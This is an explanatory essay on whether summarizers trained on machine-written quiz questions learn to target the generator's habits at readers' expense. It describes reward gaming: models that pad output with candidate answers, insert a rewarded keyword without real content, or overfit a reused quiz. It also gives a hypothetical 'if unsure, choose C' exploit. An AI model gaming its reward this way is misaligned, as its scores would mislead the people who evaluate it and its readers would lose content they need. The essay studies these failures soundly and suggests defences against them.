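# Whether summarizers can anticipate and target the questions of a changing question generator

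## How a summary is scored by questions

In automatic summarization, a computer writes a short text that keeps the important content of a longer one. Any large language model will write a summary on request, but researchers also train models specifically to summarize. One recent reason is the growth of records kept by AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks by calling tools such as a web search or a code editor. An agent's record of past steps grows until it is too long or too expensive to read. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUMONE*, trained a small model to compress such records. When its summaries replaced the old history, a coding agent read 1.09 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task instead of 4.1 million, but it solved 59% of the problems in a standard benchmark instead of 63%.

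Training a summarizer requires a way to score its summaries. The traditional measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, so it requires a human-written summary and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words. An alternative is to have one model write questions about the document and another try to answer them using only the summary. The score is the share of questions answered correctly. A summarizer trained on this score may learn to tailor its summaries to the questions. It can do this when the questions never change, and even when they are new each time, it may still learn to target the kinds of question that the question-writing model tends to ask. Few experiments have directly tested the extent of this effect.

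### The training loop

Suppose the document is a ten-page inspection report on a road bridge, and the summary has a budget (maximum length) of 150 tokens. In a round of training, the summarizer first reads the whole report and writes a summary within the budget, before seeing any questions. *Cmprsr* (Zakazov, Sharipov et al., 2025) distinguishes compressors that see the question, and can discard everything irrelevant to it, from "question-agnostic" ones, whose output has to serve whatever question comes later. Everything that follows concerns the question-agnostic kind.

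The question generator also reads the whole report. It writes a set of questions with reference answers, for instance "In which pier did the inspectors find a crack?" with the answer "the north pier". In the simplest version it never sees the summary. The questions then go to a third model, the examinee, together with the summary and nothing else: no report, no reference answers. A program or a grading model compares the examinee's answers with the reference answers, and the result is the quiz reward. For a summary S and n questions,

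$$R(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(S, q_i)$$

where a(S, q) is 1 if the examinee answers question q correctly from S, and 0 otherwise. Seven right answers out of ten give a reward of 0.7. Developers can use this number to choose among finished summaries, or they can use it to change the summarizer. Once training is over they need only the summarizer. The generator and the examinee drop out, and nobody quizzes the summaries that people or agents actually read.

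The change comes from reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs with some randomness, each output receives a score, and training updates the model's weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. This does not require examples of correct outputs.

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares summaries of the same document with each other. Zhang and colleagues, for example, draw eight candidate summaries at a time, subtract the group's average reward from each candidate's reward, and divide by the spread of the group's rewards. Training then makes candidates above the average more likely and candidates below it less likely. Including a fact that no question covers leaves a(S, q) the same for every q, so it adds no reward but uses tokens that could have gone to a fact the questions do cover. Under a tight token budget, training will tend to drop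 such facts, even ones a reader would want.

The measure a(S, q) is also imperfect, because the examinee may already know the answer or guess it, even if the summary did not convey the fact. For this reason, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, subtract a no-summary baseline from their training signal. Zakazov and colleagues first tried a reward based on question answering, but their model learned to fill its output with many possible answers instead of compressing the text well. They switched to rewarding compressed text that led a second model to the same summary as the original did.

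### What can change, and what can be fitted

The loop leaves open where the questions come from, and there are three usual arrangements.

With a fixed question list, someone writes the questions for each document once, and training reuses them whenever the document comes up. An unchanging generator produces new questions for each summary or each training step, but its weights and instructions stay the same. With a co-trained generator, training also updates the generator in response to the summarizer, usually by rewarding questions that the examinee gets wrong.

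If the list of questions is fixed, a summarizer can fit the particular questions, for example by learning that the quiz on the bridge report always includes the one about the north pier. If the questions are fresh each time, it can still fit the question distribution, which is how probable each possible question about a document is under a given generator. Suppose nine in ten of the generator's questions are about the location of the damage, one in ten are about its cause, and the summary has room for only one of the two facts. A summary that gives the location scores 0.9 on average, and one that gives the cause scores 0.1. For a reader with the opposite interests, these values would be swapped, but the summarizer has no way to learn that. "Targeting" here means keeping what the generator is likely to ask about at the expense of what readers need. If the generator is co-trained, the distribution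 itself changes, and a summarizer might then fit the way the generator changes, for example by anticipating that the next round will include questions about whatever it left out in the last one.

Ordinary testing on new documents detects memorization, because memorized questions don't help there and the summarizer's score drops. But if the same generator writes the test questions, a summarizer that has fit the question distribution keeps its score, because the generator writes similar kinds of questions about the new documents.

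Those habits can be written explicitly into a prompt. One printed in *CLaRa* (2025), a system for compressing retrieved documents, instructs a model to write as many questions as it takes to cover all the key facts in a text, with no two questions on the same piece of information. The questions must test simple factual recall, and any that need inference, reasoning or summarization are ruled out. A generator running on this prompt could therefore keep producing new questions without ever covering whether the bridge is safe, unless the report states it outright. The model also has to decide which facts count as "key".

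Zhang and colleagues score summaries without questions. They cut the agent's record into blocks of roughly 512 tokens, hide half of them at random, and measure how well a fixed second model restores the hidden blocks from the summary and the text still visible. Because the blocks are hidden at random, the summarizer has no question generator's preferences to learn. The drawback is that useless tool output is about as likely to be tested as the one line that matters.

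People disagree about whether constantly changing the quiz questions stops summarizers from targeting them. Some hold that a summarizer can then score well only by preserving the document's information. Others hold that it can still target the kinds of questions the generator usually produces, rather than particular questions.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) take a position close to the hopeful view in *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz*, where they argue for setting quiz-writing models against summary-writing ones. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, by Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), supports the sceptical view. It argues that any score computed from the source text alone implicitly contains a model of the ideal output, and that optimizing for the score means imitating that model. One of its test cases was QuestEval, a measure that generates questions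 from both the document and the summary and checks whether the other text answers them. The version tested also had, in effect, a question distribution, because it weighted the document's questions using a model trained to predict which ones the human summaries in a news dataset would answer.

Deutsch and colleagues built summaries by adding, one at a time, whichever sentence of the article raised the QuestEval score most. These summaries beat every other system on QuestEval, and on one of the two datasets they came out among the worst by ROUGE. I would not lean too hard on

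 this result alone, since ROUGE is itself a poor judge of quality and no human rated the summaries. QuestEval also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment cannot tell us what a changing generator would have done.

### The first question-based rewards

Rewarding a summarizer for making questions answerable predates today's large language models. Arumae and Liu (2018), in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, used CNN news articles that came with short human-written abstracts. They made each question by blanking out one word of an abstract sentence, as in "The first vials of an ____ vaccine should land in Liberia Friday", and the missing word was the answer. Their summarizer was extractive, meaning it selected stretches of the original text. A small network then tried to fill each blank from the selected words. The reward combined the average log-probability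 the network gave to the right answers, a graded version of a(S, q), with terms that controlled length, encouraged unbroken stretches of text, and favoured word pairs found in the abstract.

The question list was fixed, with one to five questions per article. Arumae and Liu acknowledged that the summary would leave out the content of any abstract sentence that produced no question. They therefore called it crucial to draw at least one question from every sentence, and when a sentence contained no name to blank out, they blanked out its main word. Their follow-up, *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019), kept this principle and trained the summarizer to produce summaries that answer all the questions drawn from the abstract, so that they could stand in for the document.

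The 2018 results contain an early hint of fitting. When the blanks were names of people, places and organizations, with five questions per article, the answering network filled 34.8% of them correctly on the training articles and 15.4% on articles held back for validation. When the blanks were the main words of sentences, usually verbs, the figures were 27.5% and 21.9%. Much of the larger gap for names may come from the answering network rather than from the summarizer memorizing the questions, because the network was learning from the same questions at the same time, and names vary far more than verbs from one news story to the next. The set-up was also a mild test of compression, since the system read at most 100 words of an article and kept about 40. Arumae and Liu suspected that this was why adding questions did not make the summaries more comprehensive.

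In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) took the questions from the article itself. A question-answering model used the summary to try to fill in names blanked out of the article, and the score combined the accuracy of its answers with its confidence in the correct ones. This score required no human summary, so the reward could extend to articles that had none. Training still relied on human summaries, because the reward included a ROUGE term wherever a reference summary existed, and half the weight in the training objective went to imitating reference summaries directly.

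They then had three English speakers rate summaries of 50 articles for readability and relevance.

| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| Rewarded on ROUGE alone | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Rewarded on questions and ROUGE | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| The same, plus question rewards on the test articles | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human summaries | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Fitting the measure went badly for the ROUGE-only model, whose ROUGE scores mostly rose while its summaries often began sensibly and then drifted into nonsense. Question rewards did much better with the human raters, and did best when the summarizer had trained on questions about the test articles. That training brought the summaries closer to what these readers thought relevant. Names matter a good deal in news, so questions about names may have suited the material, and there is little reason to expect the same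 result for contracts or medical records.

### A later case: Language Bottleneck Models

A more recent system comes closer to the full loop, with a free-text summary and a large language model as examinee. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a way to produce readable descriptions of what a student knows. The document to be summarized is a student's record of answered questions. An encoder model (the summarizer) turns the record into a short text, and a decoder model (the examinee) sees only that text and predicts whether the student will get other questions right. Those questions come from an existing dataset, not a question generator.

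The main training experiment used simulated students, each with some mastered and some unmastered arithmetic skills. Some also had systematic misconceptions, such as failing any multiplication that involves a 9. The encoder read 50 answered questions, and its reward was the decoder's accuracy on 20 that the encoder had not seen. GRPO updated only the encoder, using 800 students. On 200 new students, accuracy rose in every group, from 0.92 to 0.99 for students with no misconceptions and from 0.74 to 0.82 for those with three or more. A separate model, given the students' true profiles for comparison, also rated the summaries as more accurate and more specific after training.

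However, the rate at which the summaries identified misconceptions did not change significantly. This is surprising, because students with several misconceptions saw some of the largest gains in accuracy. One possible explanation is that a misconception about the number 9 affects only one or two questions out of twenty, so getting the broad skills right improves accuracy more. A teacher might well prefer to know about the misconception. The test students also faced questions from the same pool as the training students, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the summaries described the students better or only fit that pool better.

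Berthon and van der Schaar also tried to steer the encoder by rewarding it for using the word "misconception" in its summary. Within a few training steps, the share of summaries containing the word rose from under 80% to over 95%. They present this as evidence that a teacher can shape what the summaries focus on, and it does show how quickly a summarizer responds to a reward. But a summary could earn this reward by including the word without naming any real misconception.

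## What fresh questions prevent and what they leave open

The doubt left by the student experiment, whether a high score reflects a better summary or only a good fit to the questions, applies to any quiz reward. Three averages make the difference exact. For a given document, let g(q) be the probability that the generator asks question q, and h(q) the probability that a reader asks it. Write R_N(S) for the score of summary S on a list of N questions drawn from g. With an endless supply of the generator's questions, the score would settle at

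$$R_g(S) = \sum_q g(q)\,a(S,q)$$

and R_h(S) is the same sum with h in place of g. The amount by which the quiz overstates the summary's value to readers then splits in two:

$$R_N(S) - R_h(S) = \big[R_N(S) - R_g(S)\big] + \big[R_g(S) - R_h(S)\big]$$

The first bracket is the error from fitting a list. The second is the error from fitting a distribution, and N does not appear in it.

### Fitting a fixed list

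If the list of questions does not influence the summary, the score behaves like the share of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, then bounds the probability that the score differs from R_g(S) by more than ε at 2exp(−2Nε²). With 1,000 questions, the error is below 0.043 with at least 95% probability.

That guarantee no longer applies once someone uses the list to choose the summary. The lecture notes by Sutherland (2025), *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explain why: the choice depends on all the test items together, so the winner's results on them are no longer independent. The usual repair is to require that every one of M candidates score close to its true average. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2M·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability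 δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all M candidates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\left|R_N(S) - R_g(S)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates. On 1,000 questions, it widens from 0.043 for a single summary to 0.073 for the best of 1,000. On 20 questions, the margin for the best of 1,000 would be 0.51, which guarantees very little on a scale from 0 to 1.

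Training can end up at almost any text that fits the budget, so M may be enormous. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) use the same bound for short texts in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They count at most |V|^(B+1) texts of up to B tokens from a vocabulary V. By this bound, keeping the error to 0.1 for the bridge report, with a budget of 150 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, would take about 87,000 questions on that one report. They call the bound loose because it gives every string of tokens equal weight, although real writing uses far fewer of them. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

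Repeatedly reusing the list pushes the error towards that ceiling. After each round of training, the scores on the list determine which summaries become more likely, and so which ones the summarizer tries next. By round k, the relevant candidates include every summary that some sequence of earlier scores could have led to. Even if each round reveals only one bit, better or worse, there are 2^k possible sequences. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so the margin grows like √(k/N).

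Adaptive data analysis is the study of what happens to statistical guarantees when earlier results on the same data shape later tests. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares two analysts who each want m accurate averages from one sample. If the analyst fixes all m in advance, the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of m. If each choice depends on earlier answers, and the answers are plain averages, the sample may have to grow in proportion to m. The figure of 87,000 already allows for reuse, because a sample large enough to cover a whole class of candidates is safe however the search proceeds. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) puts worst-case overfitting on the order of √(k/n) for a yes-or-no prediction task with n test items and k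 classifiers scored in turn. Ignoring constants, 100 rounds on 10,000 items could produce a gap of 0.1 between test accuracy and true accuracy, against about 0.02 for 100 candidates fixed in advance.

This can happen even when an analyst isn't trying to cheat. In an experiment in *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) gave each data point 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label in a training set held up in a separate holdout set, then built a classifier from 500 of them. No classifier can be right more than half the time on such data, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had already used that set to pick the attributes.

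A language-model agent can improve on a short fixed quiz while getting worse on other questions. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, let an agent revise its own memory and its rules for selecting evidence, and kept any revision that raised its score on the same 20 questions. Over ten rounds, the average gain on those questions reached 24.44 percentage points. On 100 separate test questions, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round, and by the tenth it was a loss of 2.15. One accepted revision stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album together with its correct answer. The entry then came up for an unrelated question that also contained the word "album", and the agent dropped a paragraph it needed. That revision made 13 test answers worse and none better.

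Ordinary reuse often does much less harm. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. They found little sign of substantial overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle in 2014 as clear evidence of overfitting to reused test sets. Bertran and colleagues saw no overfitting on eight datasets when research agents received only scores, even with up to several hundred attempts. Overfitting appeared when they gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score regardless of anything else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

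None of these experiments trained a summarizer. Like the well-behaved agents, a summarizer with a fixed list of questions receives only scores, but its lists tend to be short, closer to the 20 questions that Gao and colleagues reused than to validation sets with thousands of examples. Arumae and Liu had one to five questions per article. I therefore expect memorization to be a real risk with fixed lists. They would also waste training, because once every candidate summary of a document answers the whole list, all the candidates earn the same reward and a method such as GRPO has nothing to learn from comparing them.

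### What a fresh draw changes

*The reusable holdout* describes collecting new data for each check as very costly, but as the only approach known to be safe before the paper's own method, Thresholdout. Thresholdout reveals as little as possible about the holdout set. If a result on the training data is close to the result on the holdout data, the analyst gets only the training result; otherwise the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added. A developer could protect a fixed question list in the same way. But a developer with a question generator can easily use new questions for each check instead, because a new quiz takes only another call to a model.

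Fresh questions work because the generator draws them only after the summarizer has written S. The new questions are therefore independent of S, however earlier rounds shaped it, and the expected score is exactly R_g(S). Individual scores are still noisy. For example, Jeong and colleagues use a quiz of five multiple-choice questions. If the five questions were independent, a summary with a true average of 0.7 would get two or fewer right about one time in six. This noise averages out over many quizzes and has no consistent direction that a summarizer could learn to exploit.

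Fresh questions still leave one small selection effect. If a developer uses a single fresh quiz to choose the best of eight finished summaries, the winner's score on that quiz will tend to be too high, for the same reason as before (here M = 8). Testing the winner on a second fresh quiz gives an unbiased score.

### Fitting the generator's distribution

An unbiased estimate of R_g(S) still measures only how well the summary answers the kinds of questions the generator tends to produce. Longer and more frequent quizzes make this measurement more precise, and training then fits the summarizer more closely to those kinds of questions.

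Schools provide a human parallel. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* examines mathematics and reading tests in three American states under the No Child Left Behind Act, which made regular testing compulsory. The tests predictably emphasized some of the state's curriculum standards and consistently left out others. Students did better on questions about standards that had taken up a larger share of earlier tests. A teacher can work out what this year's test will probably cover without seeing it. The comparison is imperfect because teachers might have stressed some of those standards anyway.

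Software tests can leave a similar gap. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents scored nearly perfectly on visible tests of individual features but did worse on held-out tests of whether the whole program worked as real use would require. The gap was smaller for more capable models, but even the strongest had one. Agents can fit a fixed test suite by fitting either the specific tests or the kind of test, so the gap can't be attributed to the kind of test alone. Still, adding new single-feature tests would not check whether the features work together.

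How large can the gap between the generator's average and the readers' average become? The answer depends on the total variation distance between g and h, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of questions. It equals the total amount by which g exceeds h, added up over the questions the generator asks more often than readers do:

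$$TV(g,h) = \sum_{q:\,g(q)>h(q)} \big(g(q)-h(q)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_q |g(q)-h(q)|$$

The two forms are equal because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the total excess under g on some questions must equal the total shortfall on others.

The proof that this distance limits the gap takes a few lines. For any summary S,

$$R_g(S) - R_h(S) = \sum_q \big(g(q)-h(q)\big)\,a(S,q)$$

Each a(S, q) lies between 0 and 1. Questions with g(q) below h(q) can only lower the sum, and the others can raise it by at most g(q) − h(q) each. The sum therefore cannot exceed TV(g, h). Exchanging g and h gives the same limit in the other direction, so

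$$|R_g(S) - R_h(S)| \le TV(g,h)$$

The gap reaches the limit when the summary answers every question the generator asks too often and none of those it asks too rarely.

This distance means little unless questions are grouped first. Two people seldom phrase a question identically, so comparing exact wordings would put almost any two sources at a distance near 1. Grouping questions by the fact needed to answer them makes more sense, as long as the examinee handles the different wordings about equally well.

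### Five facts and room for two

The bridge report can be simplified to five facts of equal length, with room for two in the summary. Readers ask about each fact in proportion to its importance. The question generator never changes, and it tends to ask about names and dates.

| Fact | Importance | Readers ask (h) | Generator asks (g) | g − h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Heavy lorries should not cross | 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
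| B. The north pier has a crack | 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| C. Repairs must start within six months | 2 | 0.125 | 0.1 | −0.025 |
| D. The name of the lead inspector | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.35 | +0.2875 |
| E. The date of the inspection | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.35 | +0.2875 |

For simplicity, the examinee answers a question correctly exactly when the summary contains the fact it asks about. A summary's average score is then the sum of the probabilities that a question asks about each of its two facts. The best summary for readers contains A and B. It scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 on readers' questions but only 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20 on the generator's. The summary with the highest reward contains D and E, and it scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 on the generator's questions and 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 on readers' questions.

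The gap for that summary is 0.70 − 0.125 = 0.575. The positive entries in the last column also add up to 0.575, so the gap equals the total variation distance. The bound is therefore tight, meaning that no smaller bound that depends only on this distance could hold in every case. A driver with a heavy lorry would learn from the summary who inspected the bridge and when, but not that the lorry should stay off it.

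Even if every quiz in this example has five fresh questions, the summary with D and E outscores the one with A and B about 87% of the time and loses about 7% of the time. Over many quizzes, its advantage is clear.

This can happen without the summarizer predicting a question or intending to game the quiz. At first it writes varied summaries, some with names and dates and some with safety findings. The ones with names and dates earn higher rewards on average, so training makes them more likely. The next report describes a different bridge, inspector and date, but the same kind of fact earns the reward again. Although the answers change from one document to the next, training on thousands of documents builds a preference for names and dates into the summarizer's weights. A summarizer could acquire this preference from the rewards alone, without ever seeing a question or a description of the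 generator.

### When the generator's favourite summary also serves readers

The example depends on a badly skewed generator, and someone who trusts fresh questions can fairly object that nobody would choose one like it. If g is close to h, the worry is limited by arithmetic. Let S_g be the best summary for the generator and S_h the best for readers. Applying the total variation bound once to each summary gives

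$$R_h(S_h) \le R_g(S_h) + TV \le R_g(S_g) + TV \le R_h(S_g) + 2\,TV$$

where the middle step holds because S_g scores at least as well with the generator as any other summary. Readers therefore lose at most twice the distance. If g and h differ by 0.05, training for the generator costs readers no more than 0.10 compared with the best summary they could have had.

The loss will often be smaller still, because a generator can get the frequencies of readers' questions wrong and still ask most about the right facts. Suppose it asked about the five facts with probabilities 0.3, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. Its distance from the readers would be 0.2, but the summary that scores best on its questions would still cover A and B, as readers want. That summary would score 0.55 on the quiz and 0.75 with readers, so the quiz would be a poor measurement but would still steer training well.

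Asking questions about the whole document helps in a different way, because a summarizer can then score higher by writing more concisely, cutting boilerplate and matching each name to the right event. If tighter wording makes room for a third fact without displacing the other two, some readers benefit and none are worse off. Much of what a summarizer learns from broad questions may be of this kind, which is the strongest reason to expect training on machine-written questions to help people who ask different ones.

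But asking about a broad range of facts does not teach the summarizer what to leave out. If the generator asked about all five facts equally often, every pair would score 0.4, so the reward would not favour A and B, which is worth 0.75 to readers, over D and E, which is worth 0.125. A summarizer that chose pairs at random would average 0.4 with readers, much better than under the skewed generator but well short of the best. The problem would disappear if the summary had room for all five facts, so the less room there is, the more it matters which facts the generator asks about most.

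Unpredictability also protects readers, up to a point. If nothing in the document indicates what the generator will ask, a summarizer cannot tailor its choice to the coming quiz. Its best response is to the average over all the quizzes that might come, and when that average is broad or close to h, readers benefit as before. The average can still be narrow, though. A generator that tossed a coin between the inspector's name and the date would be impossible to predict from one question to the next, and the best summary for it would still leave out the warning about lorries. (How predictable real generators are is a matter for measurement.)

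Whether the hopeful or the sceptical view is right therefore depends on whether the summary that does best under the generator's average questions, within the budget, is also close to the best one for readers. A small distance between g and h ensures this but isn't necessary, as the example of the generator with the imperfect probabilities shows. Checking how a particular summarizer does doesn't require complete knowledge of h either. A thousand independently sampled reader questions that weren't used in training would be enough to estimate its average score with readers to within about 0.043, 95% of the time. Finding out how much better another summary could have done is harder, because it requires searching for the summary readers would have preferred.

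## How predictable machine-written questions are

A summarizer can exploit patterns in a generator's questions only if those patterns carry over to new documents. Researchers have measured several such patterns, mostly for purposes unrelated to summarization, such as login security and peer review.

### Where in the document the questions come from

In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) propose replacing fixed security questions with ones that a language model writes from a document about the user, such as a record of recent account activity. If most of the questions came from the start of the document, an attacker would know what to look up. To check for this, they had ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 write 20 questions on each of three documents, then divided each document into quarters and traced each question to the quarter it drew on. Both models' questions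 came disproportionately from the beginning and the end.

Each model wrote only 60 questions. An even spread would put 25% in each quarter of the document, but if a model chose quarters at random, one quarter's share could easily fall anywhere between 14% and 36%. With only three documents, it is also hard to tell whether the models favour beginnings and endings or whether these documents happened to have the facts best suited to questions there.

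*Where is the answer?*, a 2024 paper on positional bias, reports that the answers to its film questions cluster towards the beginnings of the documents, and warns that questions written by people can show the same skew. Many writers put the important things first, so a generator that favours the opening may be asking what readers would ask. Models pick up such patterns easily. In *Look at the First Sentence* (2020), most question-answering models trained on data with answers in one position performed poorly when the answers were elsewhere.

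*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) compares reviewers' questions about machine-learning papers with questions that models wrote about papers from the same conference. It measures the share of each question's content words that also appear on the paper's first page. This share was 28% for human reviewers, 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17% for OpenAI's o3 and 55% for Qwen2.5-32B. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the spread is wide enough that a pattern found in one generator can't be assumed in another.

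This measure counts shared words and doesn't identify where a question's content came from. A question about an experiment on page seven will probably reuse some terms from the first page, because the title and abstract are there. A low share isn't necessarily good, either. o3's share is further from the human reviewers' than Gemini's is, but in the opposite direction from Qwen's.

Training can change the habit without targeting it. A smaller Qwen model's share was 50%, and it fell to 42% after the model learned to imitate reviewers' questions. The share was 27% for a version trained by reinforcement learning, which was rewarded for questions that showed effort, cited evidence and engaged with the paper's content. The reward was not based on first-page words.

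### Habits of wording

People and machines differ most clearly in how they phrase questions. In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied clarifying questions, which a search system asks when a request is ambiguous ("Do you mean Java the island or Java the programming language?"). They compared 500 questions from each of five sources, all on the same 50 requests. The models were versions of GPT and Llama that are now old, so the figures may not apply to current models.

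| Source | Average words | "Are you ..." | "What specific ..." | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.71 | 30% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT, plain prompt | 10.72 | 38% | 3% | 70% |
| GPT, varying randomness | 15.68 | 51% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT, listing aspects first | 23.53 | 76% | 20% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1, listing aspects first | 19.02 | 23% | 21% | 16% |

The plain prompt produced questions closest in length to those people wrote. The method with the longest questions first listed 40 different aspects of the request and then wrote a question about each. Despite an instruction to use diverse language and question structure, three quarters of its questions followed the pattern "Are you ...". People also favored one type of question, since four in five of theirs could be answered with yes or no.

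Most of this makes no difference to a summarizer. "What specific pier has a crack?" and "Which pier has a crack?" both require the summary to mention the north pier. Predicting the phrase "What specific" would not help a summarizer choose which fact to keep.

Wording matters more when it affects what the examinee can do with the summary. If questions reuse the document's own phrases and the examinee struggles with paraphrases, a summary that copies those phrases has an advantage over one that explains the same fact more plainly. In multiple-choice quizzes, like the one Jeong and colleagues use, a summary can also exploit the position of the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing such questions place the correct answer unevenly among the options, even when the questions are about a given text. Adding "if unsure, choose C" to a summary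 could then raise its score without conveying anything more about the document. Shuffling the options before each quiz prevents this.

### Habits of content

Predictable content is more serious, because the summarizer can use it to work out what is safe to leave out. One such pattern is asking about small details. In *Investigating Answerability of LLMs for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023), ChatGPT wrote questions from passages and judged how much context each one needed. Of the 1,278 questions left after filtering, it judged that 79.3% needed less than a paragraph of the passage. For questions it wrote from summaries of the passages, the figure was 75.7%. Later models may behave differently. But questions from a generator with this pattern would favor summaries that list separate facts, and would seldom test whether a summary kept the argument connecting them.

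A generator that sees only the document may also stay closer to it than a person would. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) compared exam questions in an eight-week university course on operating systems and found that those written with a language model's help were on average more similar to the textbook than the instructor's own. Students also scored significantly lower on the model-assisted questions. The course had only 25 participants, and similarity to a textbook partly reflects shared vocabulary. Still, the instructor knew what the class had covered and what the students were supposed to learn from it. A generator given a bridge report lacks such information about the summary's readers unless the prompt includes it.

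Different models may also ask about different things. In *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions*, Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same descriptions of planned ontologies, which are structured representations of the concepts in a field. For each of five projects, each model wrote between 8 and 35 competency questions, which are questions the finished ontology should be able to answer. Two questions counted as overlapping if a program that represents meaning as numbers rated them as similar enough.

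For a narrow task, recommending national parks by weather, crowds and location, 56.2% of the questions from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 had a close match in the other model's set. On two broader music projects, the two models had no close matches. This suggests that different models will produce similar questions about a document with only a few obvious topics, but that a broad document leaves more room for each model's own tendencies. Some of the difference may be only in wording, because a long question and a short one about the same thing can fall below the similarity threshold. The study also doesn't show how predictable any one model is, since two generators can have no questions in common even if each produces the same kinds of question every time.

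The results on clarifying questions and competency questions show that the questions models write follow patterns. But neither type is a reading-quiz question, so the results don't show how often a quiz about a bridge report would cover the lorry warning.

### Measuring predictability directly

A better test would try to predict the questions. A developer could collect documents with the questions a generator has generated about them, and label each question with the passage or fact that answers it. A second model, the predictor, would learn from these examples and then estimate, for each passage in a new document, the probability that the next question is about it. The new documents must not appear in the training examples, because a predictor trained on other questions about the same document could succeed by memorizing them.

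Suppose each document has K passages, and p(k | d) is the probability the predictor gives to passage k of document d. For n new questions, where question i is about passage k_i of document d_i, the predictor's average advantage over a uniform guess is

$$G = \log_2 K + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(k_i \mid d_i)$$

The score is measured in bits. A predictor that gives every passage the same probability, 1/K, scores zero. One that always gives the right passage a probability of 1 scores log₂K, the maximum, and one that gives a wrong passage a high probability can score below zero.

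A simpler measure, closer to the summarizer's actual problem, is how many questions the predictor's top m passages cover, where m is the number of passages that fit in the summary and the predictor ranks passages by how likely they are to be asked about. Choosing m of the K passages at random would cover m/K of the questions on average.

In the bridge example, a predictor that had learned the generator's probabilities exactly would gain only about 0.27 of a possible 2.32 bits. But the two facts it ranked most likely, the inspector's name and the inspection date, would cover 70% of the questions, compared with 40% for a random pair. A small advantage in bits can therefore help a lot when a summary has room for only a few facts.

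The readers in that example are even more predictable than the generator. Someone who knew their probabilities would gain about 0.45 bits. So predictability does harm only when the facts a summarizer learns to expect from the generator are not the ones readers ask about. A developer can check this by testing the same predictor on readers' questions.

If a small model can predict the questions, a summarizer could probably learn to as well. A small model's failure would be weaker evidence, because a stronger predictor might still succeed. Training one predictor on only the position of each passage and another on the text would also help show what makes the questions predictable. If both do equally well, the predictable pattern may be mostly about position, which is easier to correct than other patterns.

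### Varying the questions on purpose

The natural remedy is to make the generator ask a wider range of questions. In *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025) observe that language models tend to write obvious questions and neglect other kinds. Their tool, DataMorgana, was built to test systems that search a collection of documents before answering. For each new question, it picks a random document, along with a type of reader and several question characteristics drawn with probabilities the user can set. A language model then writes three candidate questions that fit these choices, and the tool filters them and keeps one.

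Filice and colleagues report that their tool's questions vary more in words, grammar and meaning than those of other tools. The general-purpose settings they list allow 32 combinations of question characteristics, but most of the choices concern wording: whether the user gives some background first, whether the question looks like a sentence or a web search, and whether it borrows the document's terms. Only one setting directly changes the kind of information requested, from a short fact (their examples are names, dates and numbers) to an open-ended explanation. A generator that tends to ask for the inspector's name could therefore keep asking for it in every style of phrasing.

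Reader profiles look more promising because they steer the model's questions towards other topics. For a medical system, Filice and colleagues suggest profiles of patients, doctors and public health authorities. For the bridge report, the profiles might be of lorry drivers, maintenance engineers and the officials who pay for repairs. The questions would still be guesses at what a lorry driver wants to know, but they would be more likely to cover the weight restriction.

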